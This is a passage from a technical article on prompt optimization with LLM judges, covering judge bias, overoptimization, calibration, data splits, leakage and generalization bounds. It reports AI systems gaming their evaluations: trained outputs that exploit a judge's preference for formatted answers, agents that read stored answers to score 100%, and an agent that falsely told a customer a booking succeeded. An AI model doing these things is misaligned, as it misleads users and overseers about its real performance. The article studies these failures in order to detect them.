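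At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 47 answers (31.3%) correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. The post does not explain why this share is lower than the one above. Most of the 47 were wrongly marked correct, as about 40 did not contain the reference answer or its main words. Over all 150 answers, 6.7% contained the reference, compared with 8.0% before training. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as the share among answers marked correct, but the table implies about 15% for those.) A word search can miss a correct paraphrase, but disagreements between the search and the judge were far less common for most other models in the same table.

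The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, it marked between 32% and 34% correct each time, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. Regrading therefore could not have exposed the problem. Fresh questions could not have exposed it either, because the SimpleQA questions were already fresh and the same judge graded them.

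Su then prompted GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the answers of several models without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The trained model, which already wrote in this style, fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA but gained 10 points on SimpleQA. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, the trained model scored slightly lower on both. Su takes these results as proof of a general bias towards structured answers. However, GPT-4o may have factual knowledge that a small model lacks, and it could have corrected some answers while reformatting them. The post doesn't report how many answers contained the reference answer after reformatting.

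A prompt's owner can test whether the judge gives higher grades for superficial additions by using code to add a heading, a stock preamble or a polite closing line to the seed prompt's saved outputs. Code can do this without changing the existing text. If the grades rise, an optimizer can gain the same points by writing a prompt that asks for those additions. The test takes one extra round of grading and no prompt search.

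Su's team replaced the long grading prompt with five lines that ask whether two answers mean the same, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the shorter prompt is better, because the old one failed in only one of 16 runs. The team also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so exploiting another loophole could look like progress unless someone searches for the reference answers.

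### Weights, selection and prompts

Researchers knew of this danger before most prompt optimizers existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the standard precedent. It found that optimizing language models harder against a reward model kept raising the reward, while an independent measure of quality rose and then fell.

Wahi's second paper examines how far such results carry over between three ways of optimizing: changing the weights, changing the prompt, and selecting the answer the judge scores highest from n that the model writes. It includes no experiments with language models, and its main illustration is a calculation with five possible outputs and two flawed judges.

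| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives it | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Grade from judge A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Grade from judge B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Judge A scores the common outputs about right but overrates two rare ones. Judge B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Without any optimization, the average quality is 0.31.

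Selection is the easiest to work through. Rank the outputs by the judge's grade and let Fᵢ be the chance that a single answer ranks no higher than output i. The best of n answers is then output i with probability

Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ

With judge A and eight answers, output c wins with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸ = 0.55, and the average quality peaks at 0.68. With 100 answers, the rare outputs d and e appear often enough to win 98% of the time. The judge's average grade is then 0.95, but the average quality is 0.29, lower than at the start. With judge B, the worthless output a wins almost every time with only eight answers.

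For weights, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × grade) and rescales, with λ up to 20. For prompts, the multiplier is exp(t × f), where f runs from −1 for output a to 2 for output e, and t is limited to between −2 and 2. A prompt in this model can therefore only shift probability towards one end of the list or the other, and only by a limited amount. The table gives the average true quality under each judge.

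| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Selection, best of 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Selection, best of 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Weights, λ = 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Prompt, strongest push allowed | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under judge A, the prompt seems to be the safest method when each is pushed hard, but that result depends on the limit on t. If t may go up to 6, the quality under judge A drops to 0.22. Real instructions also don't shift probabilities smoothly along a line, and a single sentence can change every output at once, as the keyword preamble did. Under judge B, the flaw concerns something the model already does half the time, and all three methods find it. Wahi does not claim that prompts are safer. The calculation shows only that the ranking of the methods depends on where the judge's errors lie and how hard each method pushes.

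The paper also derives a limit on the damage. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new outputs and the old ones, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved, and let M be the width of the range of the judge's errors. The judge's average error can then grow by at most

M√(d/2)

For the best of eight answers, d is at most ln 8 − 7/8 = 1.20, so the limit is 0.78 for judge A and 0.74 for judge B. The actual growth is 0.10 for A and 0.45 for B, so the limit can be loose. The limit also requires control over the outputs. Capping the number of edits to a prompt doesn't provide this control, because a short edit can change the outputs a lot.

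### Tuning the judge

One way to improve a weak judge is to calibrate it, which means adjusting it until its grades agree with trusted ones, usually by rewriting its prompt. Wahi reports six rounds of calibration on the code suite, with grades from 1 to 5 on 54 directories of code.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
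| 2 | Stricter definitions of each grade | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on the grade for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify defects | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on the grade for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reason before the grade, same rubric | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the rubric did not help. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reason before its grade, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so a judge that grades first can only use the reason to justify the grade. Even if the judge ignores an instruction in the rubric, the output order determines what it has already written when it chooses a grade.

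The change is worth copying because it takes almost no effort and its mechanism is plausible. The evidence is a gain of five directories in a single run, compared with round 5, which was the worst of the series. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is only three directories. Re-running an unchanged suite usually changed a result by at most one case, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation but doesn't establish how likely it is.

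Only 15 of the 54 directories have human reference grades, so "agreement" mostly means agreement with the model that labelled the other 39. If that model also reasoned before grading, some of the sixth round's gain could come from the two models working in the same way.

Calibrating a judge can also overfit. Wahi tuned a judge prompt on the 15 directories with human grades until it matched 12 of them (80%). On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the grades. If it still matched those 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the small subset. But the grades for the other directories were mostly machine-made, so the difference in labels may explain part of the drop.

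Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, offer a cleaner measurement because all of their labels come from the same source. They used GEPA to rewrite the rubric of a judge that reads records of customer-service agents and decides whether each agent succeeded. A program that inspects the final database supplied the labels. On the 26 selection examples, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 76.9%. On 62 test examples, it rose less than half as much, from 72.6% to 77.4%, which is three more correct verdicts and not statistically significant.

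In any case, accuracy overstates how well this judge works. Only 10 of the 62 agents had succeeded, so a judge that failed every agent would have scored 83.9%. Both versions recognized only two of the ten successes. The new rubric did reduce false passes, where the judge accepts a failed agent. They fell from 9 to 6 of the 52 failed agents. Quinn and colleagues call this "about half as often", but the reduction is one third. They argue that false passes matter most because they let broken agents through. The same holds in prompt search, where a false pass rewards the prompt that caused it.

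*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put 20 human-graded examples into a judge's prompt and raised its agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten others, though ten examples are too few to settle much. Wahi warns that even a judge that agrees well with people on ordinary outputs may misgrade a rare kind of output, with little effect on its average agreement. A search for prompts that score well with that judge can make those outputs common.

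### A second judge

A judge that wasn't used in the search can show whether a gain depends on the judge that was. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Swiss law exams. The optimizer wrote new prompts based on a judge's criticism of answers to 60 questions, then chose among them using 240 other questions. For each of four models, it ran once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the winning prompts on 2,541 test questions. The table gives the gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

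| Model that answers | Lenient judge in search: gain by same judge | Gain by strict judge | Strict judge in search: gain by same judge | Gain by lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

All eight prompts still raised scores under the judge that was not used to optimize them, although the smallest gain, 1.00, is not much larger than its margin of error. Prompts optimized with the strict judge lost about a quarter of their gain on average under the lenient one. Prompts optimized with the lenient judge kept their gain under the strict one, and for three of the four models they scored higher with the strict judge than the prompts optimized with it.

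Elganayni and colleagues recommend searching with a lenient judge. They found that the strict judge's criticism led to narrow rules about particular statutes, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structure. This fits the results, but the two judges also differ in size and maker, so we can't tell whether leniency is the cause. There was also only one search for each combination.

The two judges may also share a bias. The researchers read the ten answers with the largest gains and judged them more thorough and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer than before. If both judges score longer answers higher, a prompt that produces longer answers will raise both scores even if the legal content is no better. A second judge can expose a gain that is specific to the first, but its agreement isn't evidence of quality if both scores reflect the same bias.

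Putting several judges into the search didn't help either. When the optimizer had to raise the lowest grade from a group of judges, the prompt gained 0.79 points by that measure. It gained 0.99 with the lenient judge alone and lost 0.78 with the strict one. All three changes are small enough to be mostly noise, and this was one search with one model. Using a group also leaves fewer judges for an outside check, so a prompt owner with two good judges does better to keep one out of the search, preferably one from a different maker.

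Wu and colleagues had four other models regrade outputs from ten of their optimizer's prompts and ten of a rival's. Their optimizer's prompts led by 0.18 on a five-point scale with the original judge, and by 0.09 to 0.20 with the others. Both sets of prompts came from searches that used a model as the judge, so any style that both had acquired would cancel out in the comparison. The results support their optimizer over the rival but don't show how much either improved on an unoptimized prompt.

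### Human readers, narrower questions and code

People are the better check on biases that models share, but studies of optimized prompts seldom use them. Wu and colleagues showed ten graduate students 20 pairs of outputs from the two optimizers, unlabeled and in random order. On average, 87% of the students preferred the output that the judge had graded higher. This supports the judge's grades, but the researchers had picked only pairs that the judge graded differently, so the check can't reveal differences that the judge missed. Again, the comparison didn't include a seed prompt.

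The shop would learn more by comparing the seed's drafts with the winner's on randomly drawn messages, with the source of each draft hidden. Choosing the messages with the largest gains, as in the legal study, shows the new prompt at its best. Twenty pairs are enough to detect a large effect. If the two prompts were equally good, the winner's draft would be preferred in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. Detecting a smaller gain would require many more pairs.

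Another remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions. Instead of "Is this a good reply?", the shop could ask whether the draft names the right order, says what will happen next, and avoids promising a refund. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a search on this idea in *Evolution without an Oracle*. One model splits a task into yes-or-no requirements, another writes solutions, and a judge checks each requirement. On a set of instructions with many constraints, the share of outputs that met all of them rose from 72% with a single attempt by the same model to 95% with the search. The gain could come from the repeated attempts as much as from the narrow questions. On at least two of the four benchmarks, the judge that guided the search also gave the final grades.

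Quinn and colleagues' rubric is more direct evidence. It has five named criteria, and all three of the false passes it prevented involved something specific in the record. In one, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the original judge accepted the agent's claim. But three cases are few, and on a second benchmark the same method reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 of 47. The grade caps in Wahi's third and fifth rounds were also narrow criteria, and they did not improve agreement.

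Coded checks can override the judge on questions that code can answer. Wahi's system applies an edit only if it passes a set of coded checks and a model reviewer approves it. The system then reruns the examples and keeps the edit only if the pass rate has not fallen. In about 50 rounds of editing, it logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six of these were edits that the reviewer had read and approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%.

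None of this would have removed the keyword preamble, because it broke no format rule and it raised the pass rate, which came from the biased judge. Wahi lists no mechanical fix for judges that require particular phrases or that rank a typo above a three-year commitment. Code can enforce only the requirements that someone has written as rules. The shop could reject any draft that mentions a refund when the order record shows none, however highly the judge grades it, but a reader would still have to assess whether the draft would calm an angry customer.

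## Dividing the examples for search, selection and testing

Whichever way the shop scores its outputs, it should divide its 300 labelled messages into feedback, selection and test sets before the first run, because it can't fairly test a prompt on examples that influenced that prompt.

The first step is to remove duplicates. A customer who gets no reply may send the same complaint twice, and if one copy lands in the feedback set and the other in the test set, the prompt is tested on a message that was used to optimize it. Duplicates should be identified by comparing the text that reaches the model. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on making models answer consistently when the prompt's wording changes, removes examples whose finished prompt text would otherwise repeat across sets. By that standard, two records with the same message but different ticket numbers are duplicates if the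 prompt contains only the message.

Related examples should stay in the same set even when their texts differ. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies models that check clinical notes for missing facts. Two of its test pairs can come from the same consultation and share a transcript and list of facts, so the paper recommends splitting by consultation. For the shop, all messages about one order should go in the same set.

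Stratifying means dividing each category separately so that every set gets a proportional share of it. If 15 of the 300 messages concern technical faults, about 7% of random splits would put two or fewer of them in a test set of 100. Wahi's system also balances the examples that the seed prompt passes and fails. When stratifying conflicts with keeping related examples together, keeping them together should take priority, since slightly uneven categories do less harm than a test message related to one the optimizer has used.

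The shop then saves the list of message numbers in each set and doesn't redraw it. Redrawing after a disappointing result would amount to choosing the test set by its score. The same file can record who or what may see each part:

| Part | Model that writes prompts | Code that picks the winner | Developers during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback set | inputs, outputs, labels, errors | scores | everything |
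| Selection set | nothing | scores | total scores |
| Test set | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Developers are on the list because a person who reads the test failures and suggests a new rule leaks as much test information into the prompt as a program does. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries, used a holdout of 150 notes exactly once and changed no prompt afterwards. Under Wahi's looser rule, the system reads the test pass rate after every round but never the failures themselves. This gives early warning of overfitting when the training score rises and the test score doesn't. But a developer who stops the search when the test score peaks has used the test set for selection.

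### How much to give each part

DSPy advises that even 30 examples can be of substantial value, but recommends aiming for at least 300. For prompt optimizers, it suggests starting with 20% of the examples for feedback and 80% for selection, plus a separate test set. It notes that this is often the opposite of the split used for deep neural networks.

The likely reason is that network training and prompt optimization use examples differently. Training a network adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit the training examples, so it needs most of the data, while the validation set only has to compare a few settings. A prompt optimizer can write a rule about refunds after reading one message from a customer who was charged twice, but it needs many scored messages to find out whether the rule helps and whether it breaks anything else.

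*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of training examples from 5 to 50. Adding examples made little difference on a task about coloured objects, but accuracy kept improving on a task about geometric shapes. The paper's optimizer, LCP, used the same examples for feedback and for scoring, so the improvement could have come from having more examples for either purpose.

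The GEPA documentation recommends nearly the reverse of DSPy's split, although DSPy's tutorial uses GEPA. It suggests using 80% of the examples for feedback and 20% for selection when there are more than 200, and an equal split when there are fewer. The aim is to give the model as many examples as possible to learn from. However, the same page reports a 9% improvement on held-out data after one round with three examples, which gives some support to DSPy's view that feedback needs little data.

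With 300 development examples, DSPy's rule leaves 240 for selection and GEPA's leaves 60. If two prompts disagree on 15% of examples, the standard error of their measured difference is about 2.5 points with 240 examples and 5 points with 60. But scoring 20 candidates takes 4,800 runs with the larger set and 1,200 with the smaller. DSPy's rule seems the better default when the budget covers those runs. A larger feedback set makes sense when the inputs vary so much that a small one would miss whole kinds of failure.

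The proportions matter less when examples are plentiful. *RLPE* (2026) tested GEPA and TextGrad on one reasoning benchmark with 1,000 questions for search, 565 for selection and 565 for final scoring. Another benchmark, JustLogic, had no separate test set, so the researchers split its validation set into two non-overlapping parts.

### The early case against a selection set

Yang and colleagues did not use a separate selection set for OPRO in 2023, although they found a gap between search and test accuracy. They argued that this overfitting does little harm if every prompt overfits by a similar amount, because the prompt that scores highest on the search examples will then also do best on new ones.

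They checked this on two tasks by dividing the data into equal thirds for training, validation and testing. Averaged over three runs, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. Their results on the school maths problems also fit the argument:

| Instruction | Search examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve the problem." (seed) | 64.4% | 60.8% |
| "Let's do the math!" (found at step 5) | 78.2% | 76.3% |
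| Gain | 13.8 points | 15.5 points |

Both instructions scored higher on the search examples than on the test examples, and the better one led on both.

Li and colleagues followed OPRO's example a year later. They measured the Spearman correlation between training and validation accuracy, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.55 on two tasks. Training accuracy was also similar to or lower than validation accuracy, so they saw little overfitting and concluded that a validation set would not help.

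A correlation of 0.5 is weak support for that conclusion. If the accuracies follow bell curves, the prompt with the higher training accuracy in a random pair also has the higher validation accuracy only about two times in three. Some of the disagreement must come from noise, since a third of a 250-example task is only 83 examples. But the correlation covers all the prompts in a search, including the bad ones, while an owner has to choose among the best ones, which are harder to tell apart. In LCP's main experiments, the prompt with the best training accuracy beat the last prompt of the search in only 53% of comparisons.

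Li and colleagues also considered 250 examples too few to set any aside for validation, so they used 50 for training and 200 for testing. Moving 50 of the test examples to a validation set would have raised the standard error of a 70% test score only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.7 points.

A correct ranking of the candidates is enough to choose a prompt, but not to report its score or its gain over the seed. If every candidate scores 15 points too high, the best one still ranks first, but a prompt reported at 90% will score 75% in use. The measured gain over the seed is accurate only if the seed's score is equally inflated. Usually it isn't, because the seed was written before the search, while the winner was tuned to the examples and then picked from many candidates for its high score.

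An undated blog post, *GEPA is Better Than You Think*, found a much larger difference between the two ways of selecting. Test scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with scores on the set GEPA used during its search, and 0.87 with scores on a separate validation set. This is one person's experiment, so the exact figures mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. GEPA uses scores on the search set to choose which prompts to revise, so the candidates gradually adapt to that set. Someone with plenty of examples can add a fourth set to choose among the final candidates.

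Later work has mostly kept the sets separate. *BT-APE* (2026), which optimizes prompts for classifying software requirements, uses 30% of its examples for selection and 40% for a test that it runs once, on the final prompt.

### How many examples a comparison needs

With 24 examples, each one is worth 4.2 points, so a prompt that gets one more right by luck appears to have gained 4.2 points. How many are enough depends on how often the two prompts disagree, because examples that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions in a paired comparison, where both prompts answer the same questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with one run per prompt, it comes down to

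n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

Here q is the share of examples that exactly one of the two prompts gets right, and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gain, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a gain of size δ. The difference between the two prompts' scores on one example is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is q − δ².

If the prompts disagree on 15% of examples, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 examples. A gain of 10 points takes about 110. If each prompt were scored on different examples, distinguishing 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 examples per prompt.

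| Test examples | Value of one example | Smallest gain with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.2 points | none |
| 50 | 2.0 points | about 14 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | about 10 points |
| 200 | 0.5 points | about 7.5 points |
| 460 | 0.2 points | about 5 points |

The entry for 24 is "none" because the formula requires a gain of 19 points, and prompts that disagree on 15% of examples can't differ by more than 15 points. The formula also assumes independent examples, so ten messages about one order count as fewer than ten examples.

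The disagreement rate may be higher than 15%. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared seed prompts with optimized ones in nine combinations of benchmark and model. The share of test examples whose result changed ranged from 6% to 35% and was above 20% in seven of the nine. At a disagreement rate of 25%, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 780 examples.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows the effect of using too few examples. The study used a GEPA-style search to improve the prompts of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One search began with the agent told to be skeptical, and another with the agent told to act as a domain expert.

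| Prompts | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 correct (62.5%) | 64 correct (53.33%) |
| Skeptic first | 16 correct (66.7%) | 71 correct (59.17%) |
| Domain expert first | 16 correct (66.7%) | 61 correct (50.83%) |

The prompts from the two searches tied on the development set, each solving one more example than the original prompts. On the held-out set they differed by 8.34 points, and the domain-expert version did worse than the original. The two versions disagreed on ten held-out examples, and the skeptic version solved all ten. If the skeptic version solves one example in 12 that the domain-expert version misses, and the reverse never happens, a random set of 24 would contain none of those examples about one time in eight, so a tie on a set that small is unsurprising.

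The held-out gain is uncertain. Ji compared seven alternatives with the original prompts, and the best one's lead of 5.83 points isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. Encouragingly, the skeptic version gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples. This is a fairer estimate because Ji had already chosen that version.

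*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* similarly reports that its optimizer produced gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations but none on 47 held-out ones. One gain of 5.2 points came from eight wins and three losses. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. By then the researchers had tightened their rule so that a new prompt replaced the old one only if it also won on held-out data, which stopped them from adopting a prompt that brought no improvement.

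Wahi's best evidence of generalization is also weak. In a suite of 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 test cases. Wahi considers such close agreement unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test gain amounts to only two cases. One case fewer would have made it 5.3 points, and one more, 15.8.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud measured its effect on accuracy using 64 test questions about whether a statement is hearsay under US law. The seed prompt answered 44 correctly (68.8%). When they withheld the test questions from the optimizer, its prompt answered 47 correctly (73.4%). When they supplied the same questions as feedback, it answered 61 correctly (95.3%). Those 14 extra correct answers aren't evidence of how the prompt would handle new questions. They tested only one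 task, with an early version of their optimizer, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

Selection examples can leak into the feedback too. From the second round on, Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer reads the validation questions whose results have changed, so it uses them for feedback as well as selection. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test set. In one hearsay run, the edited prompt got five more of the 25 validation questions right and one more of the 49 test questions. Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the validation gain, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from reading the questions.

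An agent with access to files can find answers even if the optimizer doesn't leak them. Dividing the examples doesn't help if the agent can find the answers to every part. In Wahi's early tests, agents that could reach stored answers from previous evaluations scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. The pattern recurred in six suites, where runs with access scored 100% and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

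One of the 47 cases has a label that treats an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support. An honest agent could therefore pass at most 46 cases, or 97.9%, so the agents' scores of 100% showed that they had not worked out every answer from the contract. Wahi now deliberately includes such a case in evaluation suites and investigates whenever an agent passes it.

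This alarm detects agents that copy every answer. An agent that looks up only some answers may fail the planted case and go undetected, so the main protection is still to run evaluations where no stored answers exist. The planted case should also stay out of the feedback set, because otherwise the optimizer will try to write a rule that passes it.

### Fewer than 50 examples

Someone with only 40 examples can't fill three useful sets, but cross-validation makes better use of the examples by repeating the whole search. They divide the 40 into five groups of eight, set one group aside, and run the optimizer on the other 32, using those for both feedback and selection. They then test the resulting prompt and the seed prompt on the eight examples set aside. After five rounds, each with a different group set aside, every example has been used to test a prompt that was optimized without it.

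This takes five times the compute, and it measures the search procedure, since each round produces a different prompt. The owner gets the final prompt from a sixth search on all 40 examples, and that prompt has no test score of its own. A common mistake is to run one search on all 40 examples and then divide them into groups to score the winner. Those scores are not a valid test because the optimizer has already seen every group. Cross-validation also doesn't make 40 examples as informative as 400. *BT-APE* calls cross-validation the textbook protocol but uses a single split.

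Collecting more examples is often the better use of the money. At two minutes per label, a person can label 200 more messages in under seven hours. If the optimizer has already read the old examples, the new ones should go to the test set first.

If the owner can't collect more examples, they can still use the optimizer but should claim less. "Three more correct out of 20 unused messages" is more honest than "a 15-point improvement" because it shows readers how little evidence there is. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, Wahi uses no test set and relies on coded checks and a model that reviews each edit. These can stop some bad edits, but they don't estimate how the prompt will perform on new cases.

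## Keeping the optimizer from memorizing examples

Separate sets of examples can reveal overfitting but don't prevent it. Overfitting happens when the optimizer reads a few failures and adds to the prompt a rule, an exception or a worked example that fits those cases and hardly any others.

Suppose the shop starts from the first line below, and three rounds of search add the other three:

> Sort this message into one of four queues: billing, delivery, returns or technical faults. Choose the queue that can do what the customer asks for, even if the message mentions another problem first. If the message mentions a blue kettle, choose returns. For example, "You left it with the neighbour at 14, who is away until Sunday" goes to delivery.

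The second line is a general rule that could help with almost any message. The kettle rule is based on one customer who wanted to send a kettle back. It corrects that failure but will misroute the next customer, who paid twice for the same kettle. The worked example may teach the model that misplaced parcels belong in delivery, or it may only improve results on messages about neighbours.

Scoring on the selection set should remove the kettle rule, which doesn't help with any other message. But the rule can survive if the optimizer adds it in the same revision as a useful rule, or if the revision scores well by luck.

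Some optimizers are designed to collect this kind of detail. GEPA's standing instruction to the model that writes revisions includes "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the model doing the task may not have those facts later. The instruction also calls for any strategy that generalizes. Agrawal and colleagues print successive prompts for PUPA, a benchmark in which a model must rewrite a user's request so that it reveals nothing private to an outside model. One of the later prompts explains how to replace "Makau" with "a specific region" and "Yoda" with "a system name", which look like details from individual requests. They probably do little harm to the score, because they illustrate general rules. But the same passage also contains a person's full name, even though the prompt is meant to keep names out of the rewritten requests.

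### Why prompts often generalize anyway

Prompt optimizers use a language model to write the candidate prompts. It writes ordinary instructions, and only a few of those make sense for a given task. The optimizer therefore searches far fewer prompts than the 10¹⁰⁰ that are possible with 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. A search through all of those could surely find one that suited any small set of examples by accident. A short, ordinary instruction also has little room for the answers to particular examples.

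A PAC-Bayes bound turns this idea into a guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give a standard version, which for a single prompt p comes down to

R(p) ≤ R̂(p) + √( [ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ)] / 2m )

- R(p) is the prompt's error rate on an unlimited supply of similar examples.
- R̂(p) is its error rate on the m examples used in the search.
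- P(p) is the prior, the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text before anyone has looked at those examples.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The term ln(1/P(p)) is also the prompt's description length, meaning its length in a code that gives short codewords to likely texts. The term is usually larger for long prompts because each extra word makes the exact text less likely.

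Two prompts from the hate-speech experiments in the same paper serve as a worked example. The short one is "Is this hate speech?" The long one asks, in 30 words, whether a statement expresses hatred towards a group because of race, religion and so on, with intent to cause harm. The table assumes the search scored both prompts on 160 examples and sets δ at 0.1, so ln(m/δ) is 7.4.

| Prompt | ln(1/P) | Error in the search | Allowance for overfitting | Bound | Error on test examples |
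|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17.4 | 13.1% | √(24.8/320) = 27.8 points | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| Long | 83.3 | 8.7% | √(90.6/320) = 53.2 points | 61.9% | 14.1% |

The long prompt made fewer errors than the short one during the search but more on the test examples. The short prompt correctly gets the lower bound, but each prompt's bound is several times its actual error. Reducing the allowance to 5 points would take about 5,700 examples for the short prompt and about 19,000 for the long one.

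### Priors that know the task

A prior that isn't conditioned on the task spreads its probability over text on every subject. Akinwande and colleagues obtained tight bounds with such a prior in 2023, often within a few points of the test error, but they had about 10,000 examples. Madras and colleagues wanted a guarantee from 150 to 300, so before computing each prompt's probability, they gave the language model a sentence saying that they were looking for classification labels for hate speech. For the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", this cut ln(1/P) from 39.6 to 26.9. They also tried a longer text tuned to make previously successful prompts likely. For the guarantee to hold, such a text must come from separate examples, or the bound must allow for the overlap.

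The data were online comments from the ETHOS collection, labelled as hate speech or not, and the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. For 200 steps, an optimizer searched for the prompt with the lowest bound instead of the lowest error. The best prompt it found was "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 0.468. That bound allows for errors on almost half of new comments, while the prompt got 11.2% of the test comments wrong. Madras and colleagues accept that the bound is too loose to be useful by itself.

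They calculated 0.468 with a more elaborate formula than the one above, and the published figures match that formula only without the factor of 2 in its last term. With the factor, the best bound is 0.61. The simpler formula gives 0.41, so a bound below 0.5 is still possible with so few examples.

Searching for a low bound may also produce better prompts. The two prompts found this way with an informative prior had error rates of 11.2% and 10.4% on the test comments, compared with 14.1% for the prompt tuned for accuracy. However, the confidence intervals all overlap, and the results come from one small dataset.

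The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent, that they come from the same source as later inputs, and that nobody adjusted the prior after seeing them. It limits only the sampling error S − M, so a short, natural prompt that exploits a loophole in the metric can still have an excellent bound.

### TextReg

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to stop narrow rules from entering the prompt at all. They study "prompt distributional overfitting", which they define as optimization that lowers the error on the kind of examples used in the search while widening the gap to the error on a different kind. A prompt can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test and still overfit in this sense. Their measure of the problem is

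I(p) = C(p) × (1 − s̄(p))

where C(p) is the prompt's length in tokens and s̄(p) is the average scope of its rules, meaning how relevant each rule is across the whole range of inputs. Suppose the shop's four-line prompt has 80 tokens, its first two lines apply to every message, the kettle rule to 1% and the worked example to 5%. The average scope is then 0.515, and I(p) is 80 × 0.485, or about 39. Without the last two lines it would be zero, however long the first two were.

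TextReg never calculates this number, because nobody can measure the scope of a rule directly. It relies on a language model's judgment, in three steps:

1. A model reads each proposed correction and labels it a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style. It keeps only the general rules and removes names and numbers from them. A list called the RuleBank records how often each rule has come up, and a recurring rule has a better chance of acceptance.
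2. After each rewrite, the program compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, a model writes advice on shortening it. If the rules have become narrower, the advice is to generalize them.
3. The model that writes the next prompt receives both the correction and this advice. If the two can't be reconciled, the correction takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on two kinds of three-object puzzle, one about working out an order from clues and one about tracking swaps. They then tested the prompts on five- and seven-object versions, using four small open-weight models. Their comparison includes TextGrad and REVOLVE, a relative of TextGrad that also tracks how the outputs change from round to round. Each figure below is an average over the four harder test sets and the four models.

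| Method | Accuracy on harder puzzles |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 53.2% |
| REVOLVE | 54.8% |
| TextGrad with a penalty on length | 55.5% |
| TextGrad with as many model calls as TextReg | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 60.2% |

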